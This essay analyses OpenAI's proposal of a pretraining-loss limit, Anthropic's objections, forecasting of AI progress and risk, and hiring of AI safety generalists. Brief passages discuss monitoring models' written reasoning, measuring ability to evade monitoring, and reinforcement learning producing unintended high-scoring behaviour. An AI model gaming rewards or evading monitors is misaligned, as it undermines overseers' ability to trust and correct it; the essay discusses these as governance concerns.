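Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss. The loss is 1.39 for a perplexity of 4 and 0.69 for a perplexity of 2. They measure it after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives the losses that OpenAI disclosed, and the other two columns are calculated from them.

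| Model or stage | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| First model with groundbreaking results in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | 50% |

The test text is OpenAI's own computer code, which the company keeps out of its training data, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

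In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that modern AI mostly draws on the intelligence that comes from learning to predict text, so progress in prediction is the best guide to progress in general. A limit on loss would also account for more efficient pretraining, which makes compute thresholds outdated. An employee of METR, the testing organisation, made much the same point in a comment quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

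Pachocki proposed that companies agree on a first limit and not cross it until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a definite milestone. His example of a milestone, which Davidmanheim (2026) quotes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, was a successor to the current method of monitoring models' written reasoning. Pachocki expected the current method to work less and less well. Readable reasoning was the first item in Hobbhahn's plan, and in 2025 he had asked companies to tell everyone as soon as possible if it began to disappear.

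Specialists can measure a model's loss precisely, but they still have to guess where a safe limit would be. The typical probability of the correct token rose by only ten percentage points between GPT-3.5 and a model that makes discoveries in mathematics. Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score, and Pachocki wrote that he didn't know what would appear between 0.68 and 0.70.

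### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, a physicist who co-founded Anthropic and is its chief science officer, was the first author of a 2020 study that showed how predictably loss falls as developers use larger models, more data and more computing power. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss figures on 4 December and called loss "an excellent research tool", but he saw three problems with using it as a limit.

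His first objection was that loss doesn't measure much of what makes a model capable. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, rewarding a model's attempts at tasks when they score well. This teaches models to solve science problems and write good code, but doesn't change the pretraining loss. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives Kaplan's figures for several OpenAI models and the models' scores on Anthropic's index of capability.

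| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

If companies had agreed not to go below a loss of 0.89, the limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable by 12 points. Anthropic's own models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

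Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much a limit on perplexity could slow AI progress. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still became more capable over time, at about 52% of the speed of the best such models overall. If that also held for the leading companies, a limit on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress, so a year's worth of improvement would take about two years (16 months to nearly three years, given the statistical uncertainty). Ivanov was not sure that the result would hold for leading companies, especially once a limit left them no other way to improve. Halving the speed would still give safety researchers a good deal of extra time.

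Kaplan also objected that companies could shift the number without making their models weaker, for example by changing how they arrange the training or format the test. Davidmanheim had described a related problem on the day of Pachocki's essay. Anthropic's software divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the perplexity of its models. Suppose a model gives the correct next word a probability of 1/4. If the word is a single token, the perplexity is 4. If the software splits it into two tokens and the model gives each a probability of 1/2, the word's probability is still 1/4, but the perplexity is 2. A company close to a limit could therefore switch to longer tokens to raise its model's perplexity without making the model weaker.

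Measuring the loss per character instead of per token would remove this trick, but a company could still make its model look weak on a test made of code by leaving most code out of pretraining and teaching it later.

Kaplan's last objection was that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path" (quoted in The Rupture Brief). A model that learns from rewards can find ways to score well that its developers never intended. How often this leads to lasting bad behaviour is still unknown, so Kaplan's "may" is appropriate. The day before his reply, researchers at Apollo and elsewhere published a method for measuring which pressures in this kind of training make a trait more common. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds another of Anthropic's concerns, that companies could use the delay to find better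 training methods and AI might then advance suddenly once the limit ended.

Kaplan works for OpenAI's closest rival, and a company that wanted to avoid any limit could raise the same objections. But he also offered to work on shared measures, and he published figures that Anthropic had kept private. According to oaoage, he suggested combining several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had earlier proposed tracking how much of the research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents and how companies divide their computing power. These measures are closer to what people fear, but they are harder to reduce to a number that rivals would accept as a limit.

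### What took a specialist

People outside the leading companies had noticed most of these problems before Kaplan published. Mowshowitz, a commentator who doesn't build models, wrote four days earlier that perplexity measures only pretraining and depends on how a company divides text into tokens. He noted that OpenAI's pretraining had barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models had become far more capable.

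*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) had raised the main objection almost two years earlier. Caputo, who works on AI governance at Oxford, warned in January 2025 that new laws largely assumed AI would advance through bigger pretraining runs, while companies were turning to other methods. Caputo also reported growing evidence that pretraining might be "hitting a wall". That suggestion now looks premature, since OpenAI's pretraining losses fell steeply in 2026. A planner who followed the field could have seen the gap in the measure without being able to predict how fast pretraining would improve.

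Other parts of the work needed specialists. An outsider is unlikely to have thought of using perplexity, which OpenAI had tracked privately since at least 2019. Outsiders also have little basis for judging whether reinforcement learning is the more dangerous path, or for designing a test that companies can't easily manipulate. Kaplan's most useful contribution was the figures for Anthropic's models, which required access as much as expertise, because a better scientist at a university could not have published them.

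### What depends on trust

Better measurement wouldn't settle the hardest parts of the agreement. Each company now measures its loss on its own private code, and Kaplan says that only the trends can be compared directly. Suppose two companies agree to stop at a loss of 0.70, and one reports 0.71 on code that nobody else can see. The other can't tell whether this is true, and has a reason to carry on in case it isn't. If both used the same test, someone independent would have to keep it secret, since a company that saw the test could train on it.

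Pachocki acknowledged that disclosing his figures showed competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but he thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. A company that was further behind, or further ahead than its rivals suspected, might decide differently. Competition law could be another obstacle, as Mau had warned in 2022.

Altman and Brockman wrote that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, which is a political question in Collins and Evans's sense. But The Rupture Brief found no government overseer or outside verifier in their essay, although Pachocki had asked for enforcement in September. Altman had also told the UN Security Council that month that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI. Years earlier, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, in *governance of superintelligence*, had argued that stopping superintelligence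 would require "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might not work. (Among the people they thanked was Jade Leung, later of Britain's AI Security Institute.)

So OpenAI's plan has much the same gap as Hobbhahn's. Altman deals with governments all the time, so ignorance of politics can't be the reason. The three may have thought that companies could agree faster than states, or preferred rules that companies write for themselves. Altman did present the measure as a way for companies to carry out their agreement with the White House to establish safety standards.

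Kaplan's reply includes outside checks by evaluators who work inside the companies, which Altman and Brockman left out. Apollo Research, Hobbhahn's organisation, has announced a pilot of this arrangement with OpenAI. Apollo's staff have the technical knowledge to check a loss figure. But before Anthropic or Google stopped training because of that check, they would also have to believe that evaluators who depend on OpenAI for access would report a breach.

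## Whether strong researchers and experts judge strategy better

People listened to Pachocki and Kaplan on how to limit AI partly because both had done important research. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks people in AI safety defer too much to researchers, including him, on such questions. Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a neural network when it produces an answer. In *Good Research Takes are Not Sufficient for Good Strategic Takes* (2025), Nanda wrote that audiences would ask him after talks whether this work would really help with alignment, or whether it mattered if some companies ignored safety, and that they took his answers far too seriously.

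He called a good research record weak evidence of good strategic judgement, but later in the same post he called it "moderate evidence, but far from sufficient".

### What a research record shows

Nanda's main reason is that strategy gives little feedback. An interpretability researcher can usually test an idea about a model by running an experiment, but someone with a wrong idea about how governments will react to advanced AI may wait years for an answer, and even then it may be unclear. Nanda thinks some researchers thrive on feedback and do much worse without it, forming bad views of the big picture and keeping them because nothing prompts them to reconsider.

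Full-time strategists get no more feedback than anyone else, so years of practice may not have made them any good at strategy either. One reader pointed out that if people decide everybody is less reliable than they had thought, they should be less sure of what they believe, but they have no reason to listen to somebody else instead.

Nanda's other argument does distinguish researchers from some of the other people who might do the planning. Strategy depends on knowledge that nobody checks for when hiring a researcher, such as whether a government might take over AI development in something like the Manhattan Project, how much companies would pay to make their systems safer, and which companies are likely to reach AGI first. A planner also needs a view on whether there will be a single winner, and on whether misuse, accidents or loss of control is most likely to cause disaster.

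Nanda does think a planner needs to know the technical field, but only well enough to notice when they are saying something deeply confused, or they need experts close at hand who will notice. A planner should also have some sense of what a technique might eventually achieve. Writing efficient code and knowing all the latest papers are crucial to research but matter little for planning. This is close to interactional expertise, except that Nanda would let access to specialists replace some of it.

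He makes a partial exception for groundbreaking work, such as Chris Olah's early research on circuits, the small groups of connected units inside a network that together perform a recognisable function. Doing such work several times is better evidence than doing it once, which could be luck. But it is mainly evidence that someone can pick ambitious research goals and reach them, and weaker evidence that they can tell which goals will matter when AGI arrives.

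Some invented figures illustrate how useful weak evidence can be. Suppose that research skill and strategic skill both follow a bell curve, with a correlation of 0.3. Researchers in the top 1% would then average 0.8 standard deviations above the mean at strategy, about the 79th percentile, and roughly one in five would be worse than average. Now suppose that a rough test of strategic judgement had a correlation of 0.5 with actual strategic skill. A funder who took anyone in the top tenth on that test would get slightly better strategists, averaging 0.9 standard deviations above the mean, and could leave most of the best researchers to continue their research.

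### Replies from a researcher and a policy specialist

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, replied that researchers have some advantages. People who know machine learning can sometimes tell whether someone else knows what they are talking about, which helps them decide whom to trust. Prominent researchers also get confidential information and time with important people, whether or not their views on strategy are good, and this access generally improves those views. One drawback is that people try harder to persuade them of things, but Shlegeris thought the net effect was probably still positive.

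For choosing planners, the advantage in deciding whom to trust matters more than the advantage in access to information. In 2022, tlevin wanted policy staff to have this ability, and a planner who lacks it can't make much use of the experts Nanda would have them consult. But a person doesn't have to be a top researcher to notice that someone is bluffing. Access to information comes with prominence of any kind, so the head of a government agency would have it too.

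Shlegeris also suggested asking people whether they try hard to have good views on strategy. Many will openly say they don't, and then nobody needs to defer to their offhand views.

A commenter who works on strategy in AI policy agreed with Nanda but thought the type of research mattered a great deal. They thought interpretability makes strategic thinking harder to learn because it is so experimental and gives such good feedback. They said that research on AI's effects on society is slower and teaches more strategic thinking, and that many social sciences also train it well. Their examples of good strategists were the political scientists Francis Fukuyama and James C. Scott and the British political adviser Dominic Cummings.

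The same commenter listed what the best strategists they knew had in common:

- a feel for power, enough to read a leaked group chat between ministers and quickly write two pages on who had influence over whom;
- the habit of dividing the future into separate scenarios and working through each;
- the ability to go into detail where it matters and come out again;
- wide reading, or experience in several different worlds, such as finance and defence;
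- skill at translation, for example explaining why computing power is a useful thing to regulate to politicians who have never heard of a GPU;
- a tolerance for everyone thinking they are wrong;
- up-to-date knowledge of the main problems and of what leading people think about them, which some junior people have and some senior people lack.

Nanda thought interpretability trained some of these, such as thinking in scenarios, moving between detail and overview, and perhaps putting up with disagreement. He agreed that knowledge of politics, power and economics was more relevant. The list describes Jade Leung's work at Britain's AI Security Institute better than it describes most research posts, and nothing in it requires having published in machine learning.

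### How anyone could tell

Nanda asked how the commenter knew who was good at strategy when nobody finds out who was right. The commenter mostly looked for people who had influenced policies such as President Biden's executive order or chip export controls, or who had spotted a gap in governance or technical safety years before others saw that it mattered.

Nanda doubted both signs. He thought political influence was a very different skill, since many influential politicians have been incompetent in other ways, and that spotting a gap early was just a good forecast. The commenter agreed that it was a forecast, but pointed out that the usual measures of forecasting would miss it. The best known is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Someone who gives an event 80% scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.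 A person who sees a problem that nobody else has thought of hasn't answered a forecasting question, so there is no probability to score.

The list of skills has the same weakness. The commenter based it on people they already considered good strategists, so it can't show whether those people really were.

A LessWrong moderator who recommended Nanda's post to readers asked how anyone evaluates views on strategy. The moderator added that many people who have shown strategic skill also have an agenda, so their statements may serve that agenda rather than reflect what they believe. Nanda had no great answer. He said the people who seem competent disagree a lot, so they can't all be very right. He gives some credit to people, including Shlegeris and Olah, who took positions in a field he knows well that he first thought wrong or even ridiculous but later accepted.

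Only people who know a field well and have been wrong about it can use that method. It also tests judgement about research rather than strategy. Another commenter warned that experts on one kind of AI strategy, such as which alignment methods to back, may be well behind on another, such as what governments should do, and that even skilled strategists go out of date.

### Technical detail and large decisions

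Another exchange in 2025 was about whether technically minded people hold up decisions they ought to allow. Someone with experience of OpenAI had argued that coalition politics usually limits big changes within companies much more than a lack of technical knowledge does. A commenter replied that the argument can be lost because of a lack of technical detail.

The commenter described how this happens. Someone makes a large claim, such as that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction, but can't prove it from technical details because no such system exists to experiment on. A listener used to narrower, firmer claims finds a step that is unjustified or might be wrong. The speaker thinks the flaw doesn't change the conclusion, and doesn't try to fix it because getting every detail right might take a decade. The listener decides that the speaker doesn't know the subject and goes back to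 narrower questions, and the larger issue ends up ignored.

The person with OpenAI experience accepted that this can be a problem. A third participant thought details matter more often than the first speaker suggested. In their view, ignoring details is a core failing of people drawn to abstract thought, and is very common on LessWrong. They quoted the researcher Richard Ngo, who had written that Yudkowsky has excellent intuitions about the broad direction of progress, but that such abstract intuitions leave out the particulars on which a solution to alignment would probably depend. The third participant thought this mattered more for people working on solutions than for people trying to draw attention to a problem.

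The commenter answered that there probably isn't time to work everything out first, so governments must be able to act on arguments with gaps. These arguments also help researchers choose experiments. The commenter believed that people who had taken them seriously did more relevant experimental work on average.

Neither side offered evidence about which fault is more common, and the answer probably depends on which people one works with. A planner can judge a particular objection without settling that, by asking whether the recommendation would change if the objection were right. A company could use longer tokens to get round OpenAI's proposed limit, so that objection had to be dealt with before anyone signed, even though it looks minor. It wouldn't affect an argument that governments should prepare for an AI emergency, which doesn't depend on how software divides text. But the planner has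 to understand an objection to apply this test, and someone who couldn't follow the point about tokens would have to take another person's word for whether it mattered.

### A tournament on existential risk

Forecasting is the closest thing to a test of who judges these matters best. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 89 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other large dangers, and 80 superforecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) explains that superforecasters earned that name by finishing in the top 2% of a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, or by being highly accurate on a public forecasting site. Most superforecasters are generalists.

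The participants made and discussed forecasts in four stages, and could earn money for accurate forecasts and persuasive explanations. Since nobody can yet check a forecast about 2100, the institute also rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. AI specialists put the chance that it would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and superforecasters put it at 0.38%. Few participants changed their minds after months of argument, even among the most active.

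Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people sought evidence for what they already thought, especially on questions where they would not soon be proved wrong. Those most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried other people were.

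Participants gave more ordinary explanations. One spent about 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics, then waited more than a week for comments and had forgotten the details by the time they arrived. Another doubted that written comment threads could ever settle such complicated questions. Better conversation might not have helped much, though. In a later project, the institute asked a small group of worried experts and a group of sceptics, mostly superforecasters, to look together for the questions that divided them. The worried group put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, the sceptics put it at 0.12%, and neither group changed its estimate substantially.

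The experts and superforecasters differed in more than technical knowledge, so the gap between 3% and 0.38% shouldn't be read as its effect. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and many effective altruists were already worried about AI. One reader of the results noted that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suspected that the experts who agreed to spend months debating the end of the world were unusually open to strange ideas. Skilled forecasters also don't all agree with the superforecasters. Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, though that estimate came from only 13 people answering a differently worded question.

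The wording of a question can greatly change people's estimates of extinction risk. When the institute surveyed the public, people who answered in odds, such as one in a million, gave estimates about six orders of magnitude lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute thought wording would affect the tournament's participants less, because the experts had mostly made up their minds beforehand and superforecasters are used to probabilities, but nobody had tested this.

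### How the short-term forecasts turned out

By September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual results of four tests of AI.

| What happened | AI specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
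| Score reached on MMLU, the exam in 57 subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The specialists did better than the superforecasters on every line of the table, but the results still surprised them badly. If the four results had been independent, the specialists' figures would have implied about a 1 in 500 chance of all four happening, and the superforecasters' about 1 in 32,000. The results weren't independent, because someone who underestimated AI in general would have missed all four, so each group's errors are closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones.

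Over all 38 questions, experts forecasting in their own subject and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Both did far better than educated members of the public. But individually, neither experts nor superforecasters beat two very simple rules, assuming nothing will change and extending the current trend. The rules were helped by questions about rare events that didn't happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but still did not beat extending the trend.

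The forecasts on climate technology suggest another reading of the AI results. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, so their errors were smaller on the AI questions but larger on these two. Perhaps AI specialists understood their subject better in 2022, or perhaps specialists tend to be hopeful about the technology they study, which happened to help their forecasts on AI. Four AI results are too few to tell whether either explanation is right.

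### Forecasts since 2025

The institute has since set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, which surveys computer scientists, people in the AI industry, economists and policy researchers, along with superforecasters and the public. In August and September 2025 it asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of seven famous mathematics problems. People had solved one of the seven in 25 years. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert said 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. All the types of expert, the superforecasters and the public gave similar answers.

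One solution in 25 years is a rate of about 4% a year, which gives a chance of about 9% by the end of 2027 and 19% by the end of 2030. The panel's answers for this decade were close to these figures, which assume that AI gets the credit for any solution. Some panelists who gave low answers said that the problems needed deep creativity, which they thought current AI lacked. Others relied on a rule that no prize can be awarded until two years after publication, which mattered only if the question required a prize. Panelists who gave high answers often cited the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems. That problem turned out to be Navier–Stokes, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. In September 2026 OpenAI, not Google DeepMind, published a solution that its AI had found, with a computer-checked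 proof.

Active researchers' forecasts had been further off. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median estimate was that AI would solve a problem of this kind in about 2054.

Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, compared forecasts of AI progress over the previous 18 months with what had happened. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts had underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies had mostly overestimated it slightly, and it would have been reasonable to expect what they promised in six months to take six to 18. These leaders had seen unreleased models and had products to sell, so better judgement explains at most part of their better record.

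Todd included his own mistakes. In August 2025 he expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematical problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He gave two reasons for such errors. First, progress had sped up in 2024, and he had placed his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. Second, he had failed to appreciate that, at the low end of a test, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. Someone expecting scores to rise by equal amounts would have predicted a rise from 10% to only 12%. He says he had corrected both errors by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then improved. Finding the errors took attention to the data and some understanding of how scores behave, but not a career in machine learning.

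The Forecasting Research Institute published its most recent results on long-term progress in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

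Leaving out the "if" makes these dates sound firmer than they are. An 80% chance that AGI comes this century, and a 50% chance that it comes by 2050 if it does, give about a 40% chance that it comes by 2050. The question is also about what a panel will think, which isn't quite the same as what will be true. The institute corrected its report and the post *Introducing LEAP* after critics found an error in how it had presented an earlier question of this type.

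The superforecasters have changed their minds more than the experts. In 2022 they put the chance of AGI by 2070 at only 13%, though they used a different definition of AGI. On a ten-point scale of how much AI will matter by 2040, superforecasters who answered in both 2025 and 2026 raised their ratings by 0.39 points and experts by 0.20, which left the two groups close together.

The pace of AI progress soon surprised both groups again. METR measures the length of the software tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time, in hours of skilled human work. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR put Anthropic's Mythos at 3.1 hours.

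### From a forecast to a plan

A planner who wants to know how fast AI will improve should therefore listen to AI specialists somewhat more than to generalists, and should expect both to underestimate the pace. This is useful for a plan like Hobbhahn's, which depends on how soon AI might replace top researchers. But short-term accuracy gives little help in deciding whose risk estimates to trust. In the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on short-term questions and beliefs about risk by 2100, and the most accurate forecasters included people with high estimates and people with low ones. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the institute says it wants to identify the LEAP members who forecast AI benchmarks most accurately and see what they believe about other topics, which would be a better version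 of the same check.

Waiting won't settle the matter either. Survival to 2100 would barely favour one group over the other, because the specialists gave humanity a 97% chance of avoiding extinction from AI by then and the superforecasters gave it 99.6%. Short-term forecasts haven't offered much of a test so far, because the worried and the unworried gave the same answers to many of the questions, as Avital Morris and the institute acknowledged when they planned further research. In the later project with the two small groups, the best question found was expected to narrow a gap of twenty percentage points by about one.

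The gap may also matter less to a planner than it seems. Suppose a policy would reduce the risk of extinction from AI by a tenth. If the risk is 3%, the policy would save 24 million of eight billion people in expectation, and if it is 0.38%, about 3 million. A government that believed either figure would spend a great deal on that policy. Despite their disagreement, both groups in the tournament thought AI should be a priority for extra resources.

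The tournament had no question on whether the policy would reduce the risk, which is what the planner most needs to know. Before it began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to this purpose, because feedback on accuracy is slow and short-term events that stand in for long-term ones are hard to find. Morris and the institute later wrote that it wasn't always obvious how policymakers should use the results, and proposed asking how likely an event is under different policies.

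Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. The blogger Scott Alexander explains this in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) using elections and the economy, but the same thing could happen with AI. Suppose forecasters say that serious AI accidents are more likely in 2028 if a government passes a strict safety law in 2027. They might be right, and the law might still prevent accidents, because governments are most likely to pass such a law when systems are already going wrong. To learn what effect the law has, the planner has to compare futures with and without it that are otherwise alike.

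AI systems may make such comparisons practical, since they can forecast hundreds of combinations of conditions, too many for a human team. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that AI systems likely matched superforecasters on its standard test in 2026. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters beat the ten best AI forecasters in another contest that summer, but by a margin far too small to rule out luck. If forecasts become this easy to produce, skill at forecasting is a poor reason to move someone out of technical research.

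However, according to Alexander, AI forecasters did much worse on questions with an "if" in them when the institute tested this about a year earlier. The experts he spoke to thought AI forecasters were still behind the best people. The institute is now testing them on a computer strategy game, where researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what difference it makes. AI systems have also made the same mistake as people about AI. In the summer of 2026, the best AI and human forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year.

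Someone also has to think of a policy before anyone can forecast its effects. The commenter who listed for Hobbhahn what a plan centred on government might contain was doing this, and a Brier score doesn't measure that work.

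## The shortage of generalists in 2026

Plans also need people to carry them out by hiring researchers, choosing between grant applications, running training programmes and arranging meetings with officials. People in AI safety call those who do this work generalists. In April 2026, staff of Kairos and Constellation argued that generalists had become harder to find than researchers. Kairos trains people for careers in AI safety, and Constellation runs a shared workspace for the field in Berkeley.

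If they were right, the shortage affects who does the planning, because an organisation that can't find a manager or grant-maker may give the job to a researcher it already employs.

They relied on about 30 conversations with senior leaders over six months, two years of running training programmes, and their own hiring experience. They expected around 20 research fellowships to train 2,000 to 2,500 people during the year, and about seven programmes for other roles to train roughly 300. Research vacancies often attracted dozens of qualified applicants. Other vacancies attracted hundreds of applications, but often five or fewer applicants were competent, committed to the cause and knew enough about AI safety.

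The training figures are weaker evidence of a shortage than they look. The same post estimated that AI safety employed a few thousand researchers and a few hundred people in other roles, a ratio of roughly ten to one. The ratio among trainees is seven or eight to one, so research made up no larger a share of training than of jobs. The training total may also count some researchers more than once, because they commonly take several programmes in a row.

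The figures also do not separate technical work from planning. Several of the research fellowships are for people who study AI policy, and two of the other programmes prepare people for policy careers in Washington and Brussels. Someone who writes a paper on what an AI law should contain probably falls in the larger group, and someone who helps a senator draft that law in the smaller one.

The counts of qualified applicants are better evidence, but they depend on what the employers required, and the post did not name the employers. If "qualified" includes already knowing the field, almost no experienced manager from outside it would qualify.

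Kairos and Constellation also had a reason to find a shortage of generalists, since the post announced their new Generator Residency, a three-month programme for 15 to 30 of them. But Kairos also runs what it calls the largest research training programme in the field, so it could have benefited from a shortage of researchers too. The two organisations claimed that generalists were harder to find than researchers, not that they do more good. They added that each extra researcher seemed to be contributing less than before, especially outside the top tenth. Kairos later raised $50 million to expand its programmes and said it had doubled in size in six months.

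### Which of the jobs involve planning

The post addressed the objection that some of those hundreds of applicants must be able to do operations work. It distinguished "hard ops", such as finance, law and personnel, from "soft ops", such as managing programmes and developing talent. An experienced accountant can do an AI safety organisation's accounts without knowing anything about AI, but a programme manager needs an independent view of the field, because the job includes noticing opportunities that someone without one would miss.

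Most of the planning is in the second group. A grant-maker decides which research gets money, and a founder decides what a new organisation will attempt. A programme manager who chooses mentors for a hundred trainees has some influence over what they study. Recruiters and chiefs of staff influence other people's decisions, while communications staff mostly explain those decisions. So the shortage is partly of planners, but many vacancies are for people who would support planners or carry out their decisions.

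*What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* describes a mixture of operational work and research in the residency's first summer. One resident worked as chief of staff to the founder of a new organisation, mostly on recruiting. Another built a shared directory of candidates so that organisations could stop passing spreadsheets to one another. A third ran an exercise simulating how parts of the US government would respond if AI suddenly began to improve very fast, which is close to strategy research. A fourth did research on whether language models can report what their training has taught them.

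Kairos and Constellation hoped that most residents who wanted a job would have one within a year, so the programme's main result won't be known until August 2027.

### Weeks or years

The April post proposed training ambitious junior people. A small interview study, also published in 2026, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about who was missing. Two people trying to move into AI safety, one from operations and the other from technology management, ran the study. They approached about 20 organisations, seeking interviews with senior staff responsible for operations and building teams. Twelve replied, and the study draws on seven interviews and one written answer. One interview was a second conversation with the same person, so the eight responses may have come from only seven people. Most worked on governance or on helping the field to grow, and few on technical research.

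Several of them said they could find plenty of motivated junior people but lacked senior professionals who knew how companies, governments and charities work. They thought such a person could learn enough about AI safety for most generalist posts in weeks, while professional judgement and outside contacts take years to develop. One organisation hired a senior professional with no background in AI safety to deal with outside institutions, and reported that the recruit learned enough within weeks and was soon very effective.

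A commenter who had run a small AI safety organisation in Australia and New Zealand doubted that anyone could learn so fast without a great deal of individual mentoring, which he didn't think organisations provided. He suspected that people who believed otherwise had low standards. He added that people in the field hold very different worldviews, and that someone who has read a few bullet points about each will wrongly think they understand them. He accepted that an accountant could stay an accountant, but said that organisations promote people, and that someone hired without a grasp of strategy may later get a job, there or elsewhere, that requires it.

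His point about promotion is the strongest reason to doubt the estimate of "weeks". A few weeks may well be enough to learn to arrange meetings with a ministry, and the study's one example was a job of that kind. They would hardly be enough to learn to choose which of two alignment projects to fund. The fieldworkers Collins and Evans mention spent a year or two among specialists just to follow their science. Research managers fall between these two cases, and the study's participants disagreed about them. One thought a strong project manager without some research background would struggle, and another thought seniority mattered more.

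The study is too small to show how common any of this is, as it acknowledges. It was written by generalists looking for a way into the field, who admitted that this inclined them to see a gap. One leader of a small research organisation told them that hiring generalists was no longer among its main problems, because it had found the right person through a personal recommendation.

Another possible explanation for the missing applicants is that suitable people exist but employers can't recognise them. Employers usually hired through recommendations, and they found that AI-written applications had made it hard to tell who could think clearly. Some also struggled to interpret a career in consulting or government. A commenter who ran a careers course was surprised to hear of a shortage of senior people, because the course attracted relatively many of them, often generalists interested in AI safety.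 If so, training more people will help less than introducing employers to those who are already looking. Several of the residents spent their summer on such introductions, including a three-day workshop for experienced professionals considering a move.

Senior people who move into AI safety also leave behind useful work in other fields. When Kairos announced its funding, a reader asked why someone with ten years' experience in feeding the homeless or in public health should leave that work for AI safety. The reply was that two doctors with a public health background were doing exceptional work on AI risk. Their example shows that such moves can succeed, but it doesn't show what their old field lost.

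The interviews also describe what happens when organisations can't find suitable generalists. Some researchers had become managers out of a sense of duty, and used courses and AI tools to learn how to lead people while doing the job. At another organisation, people without an operations background were running operations, and their work needed correcting. In such cases the organisation loses research and gets mediocre management. Hiring a competent manager from outside would have avoided both problems, so a shortage of generalists can be a reason for researchers to leave research even when nobody thinks they would be good at the new job.

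### Fellows who can't explain the danger

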